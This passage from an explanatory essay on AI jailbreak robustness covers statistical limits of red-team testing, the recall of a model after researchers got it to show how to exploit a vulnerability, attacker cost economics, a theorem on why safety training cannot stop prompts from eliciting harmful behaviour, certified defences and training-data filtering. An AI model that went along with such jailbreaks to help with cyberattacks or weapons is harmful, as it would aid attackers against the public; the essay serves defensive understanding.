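The last two costs are statistical lower bounds, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says are "not a certificate of safety". By the 3/n rule, if a random sample of 1,000 combinations of techniques contains no universal jailbreak, up to one in 333 of all combinations could still be one. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so up to 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks if the sample was representative.

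The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that jailbreaks have since been found in the most advanced models, including a universal one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Progress in one field may not carry over to others. Using expert-guided attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, they found about as many in the newer model, or more.

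### The recall of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 shows that a developer can greatly reduce jailbreaks, but testing may not rule out universal ones. Before releasing the model in June 2026, Anthropic ran an automated attack that could go back and try again whenever the model blocked it. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives the success rate as 5.4%, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, though the tasks were mostly simple. In about 1,000 hours of attacks, participants in a public bounty programme then found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks and no universal one. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate, that result is still consistent with one every 333 hours or so.

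Three days after the release, the US government restricted foreign access to the model because Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, since several weaker models could do the same things. The company had an interest in saying so, but outsiders can test those models on the same tasks.

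Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99% figure covers only that one technique, and Anthropic writes that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible".

What counts as a jailbreak can also change. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.1 aim to block the same risky exchanges as those on Fable 5, except that they allow some vulnerability discovery. A request that needed a jailbreak in June may therefore not need one on Fable 5.1, so a drop in jailbreaks could partly reflect a change in the rules.

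Much still depends on these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and limits Mythos to approved organisations. Outside scrutiny may also have weakened. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model that the UK body did not test before release.

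### What does a higher cost achieve?

A defence has eliminated a class of jailbreaks only if no amount of work can produce one. If finding a jailbreak takes seven hours instead of ten minutes, an expert with a free day will probably succeed. The added time is still a large improvement, because it stops people who lack the skill or patience and gives the developer longer to notice the attempts.

The time needed to find a jailbreak depends on whose hours evaluators count. Participants in the public challenge produced one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of work, a total that includes many people who made no progress. The UK institute's seven hours is the time its own specialists needed. Neither figure predicts how long a different attacker would take, and automated search may reduce the human time further.

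Attackers also have to find a jailbreak only once, because they can share it. If one takes 40 hours to find and 1,000 people use it, that is less than three minutes of work per user. Developers can limit how widely a jailbreak is used by finding and blocking it quickly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it keeps customer data for 30 days for this purpose and expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak.

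The difficulty of a jailbreak also has to be weighed against what the attacker gains from it. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. A jailbreak that finds only well-known vulnerabilities scores zero overall. An attacker who needs an ability that several models share can choose the least protected one, so a strong defence on one model may do little to prevent that kind of harm.

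### Can training make a harmful answer impossible to prompt?

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that making a behaviour unlikely does not stop prompts from eliciting it. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Safety training reduces the weight of the bad component, but a prompt can raise it again, because each sentence that the bad component is more likely to produce shifts weight towards it.

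Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component rise tenfold with each sentence. They are about even after six sentences and about 100 to 1 after eight. If further training lowers the starting weight to one in a trillion, the attacker needs 14 sentences instead of eight to reach the same odds. The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of how rare the behaviour is.

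Training may even help the attacker if it makes the two components easier to tell apart, because each sentence then carries more evidence. With a ratio of 100 instead of ten, three sentences are enough to raise the odds from one in a million to even.

The theorem requires that the bad component has some weight and that the prompt can keep supplying evidence for it. A real model may not divide neatly into good and bad components, and it can read only a limited amount of text. The proof also shows that a suitable prompt exists, not that anyone can find it. It covers only the model itself, so a classifier outside the model can still block the prompt or the answer. This fits the results for Constitutional Classifiers, where most of the protection came from the classifiers rather than from refusal training. But the classifiers are trained models too, and people have found inputs that they misjudge.

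### Guarantees within a fixed distance

For some classifiers, a developer can prove that no small change to the input will alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) show how in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no change smaller than R can alter that answer:

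R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers on a noisy copy. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier answers "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies and "dog" for the other 10%. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. An attacker could change one value by almost 0.64, or all 150,528 values in a typical small colour image by about 0.0017 each, and the answer would still be "cat". If 99% of the copies gave "cat", R would rise to 1.16. More noise also increases R, but only if the classifier can still recognise the image.

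This guarantee eliminates a class of failure, because it covers every change within the radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, because developers have to estimate the two probabilities by sampling, and it doesn't show that the original answer was right.

Language has no obvious equivalent of this radius. A radius that counts changed words would include some requests that deserve different answers, since adding "not" changes only one word but reverses a sentence's meaning. It would also leave out many requests that deserve the same answer, such as translations, which change every word. A radius based on meaning would need a reliable way to measure meaning, and a model that measures it can make mistakes that attackers exploit.

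A defence can offer guarantees against narrower changes. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who adds up to a fixed number of tokens to the end of a harmful request. Their defence removes tokens from the end one at a time and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. One of those versions is the original request, so the defence catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the plain request. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request.

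### Removing the knowledge

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and teaches the model not to share it. Developers can instead filter that knowledge out of the training data, so the model has less of it to share. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can switch off classifiers that run outside the model and can retrain the model itself. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

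O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Methods that suppress knowledge after ordinary training failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

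But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. An attacker with the right document, or a model that can search the web, may be able to supply what the filter removed. The experiment also used fairly small models, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

Filters also miss some dangerous material. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered information about weapons of mass destruction out of a model's pretraining data. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. A stricter filter would remove more, but would also discard more of the ordinary science that students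 and doctors need.

Cybersecurity is even harder to filter, because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. A model that has learned to find and fix software bugs has also learned much of what it needs to exploit them.
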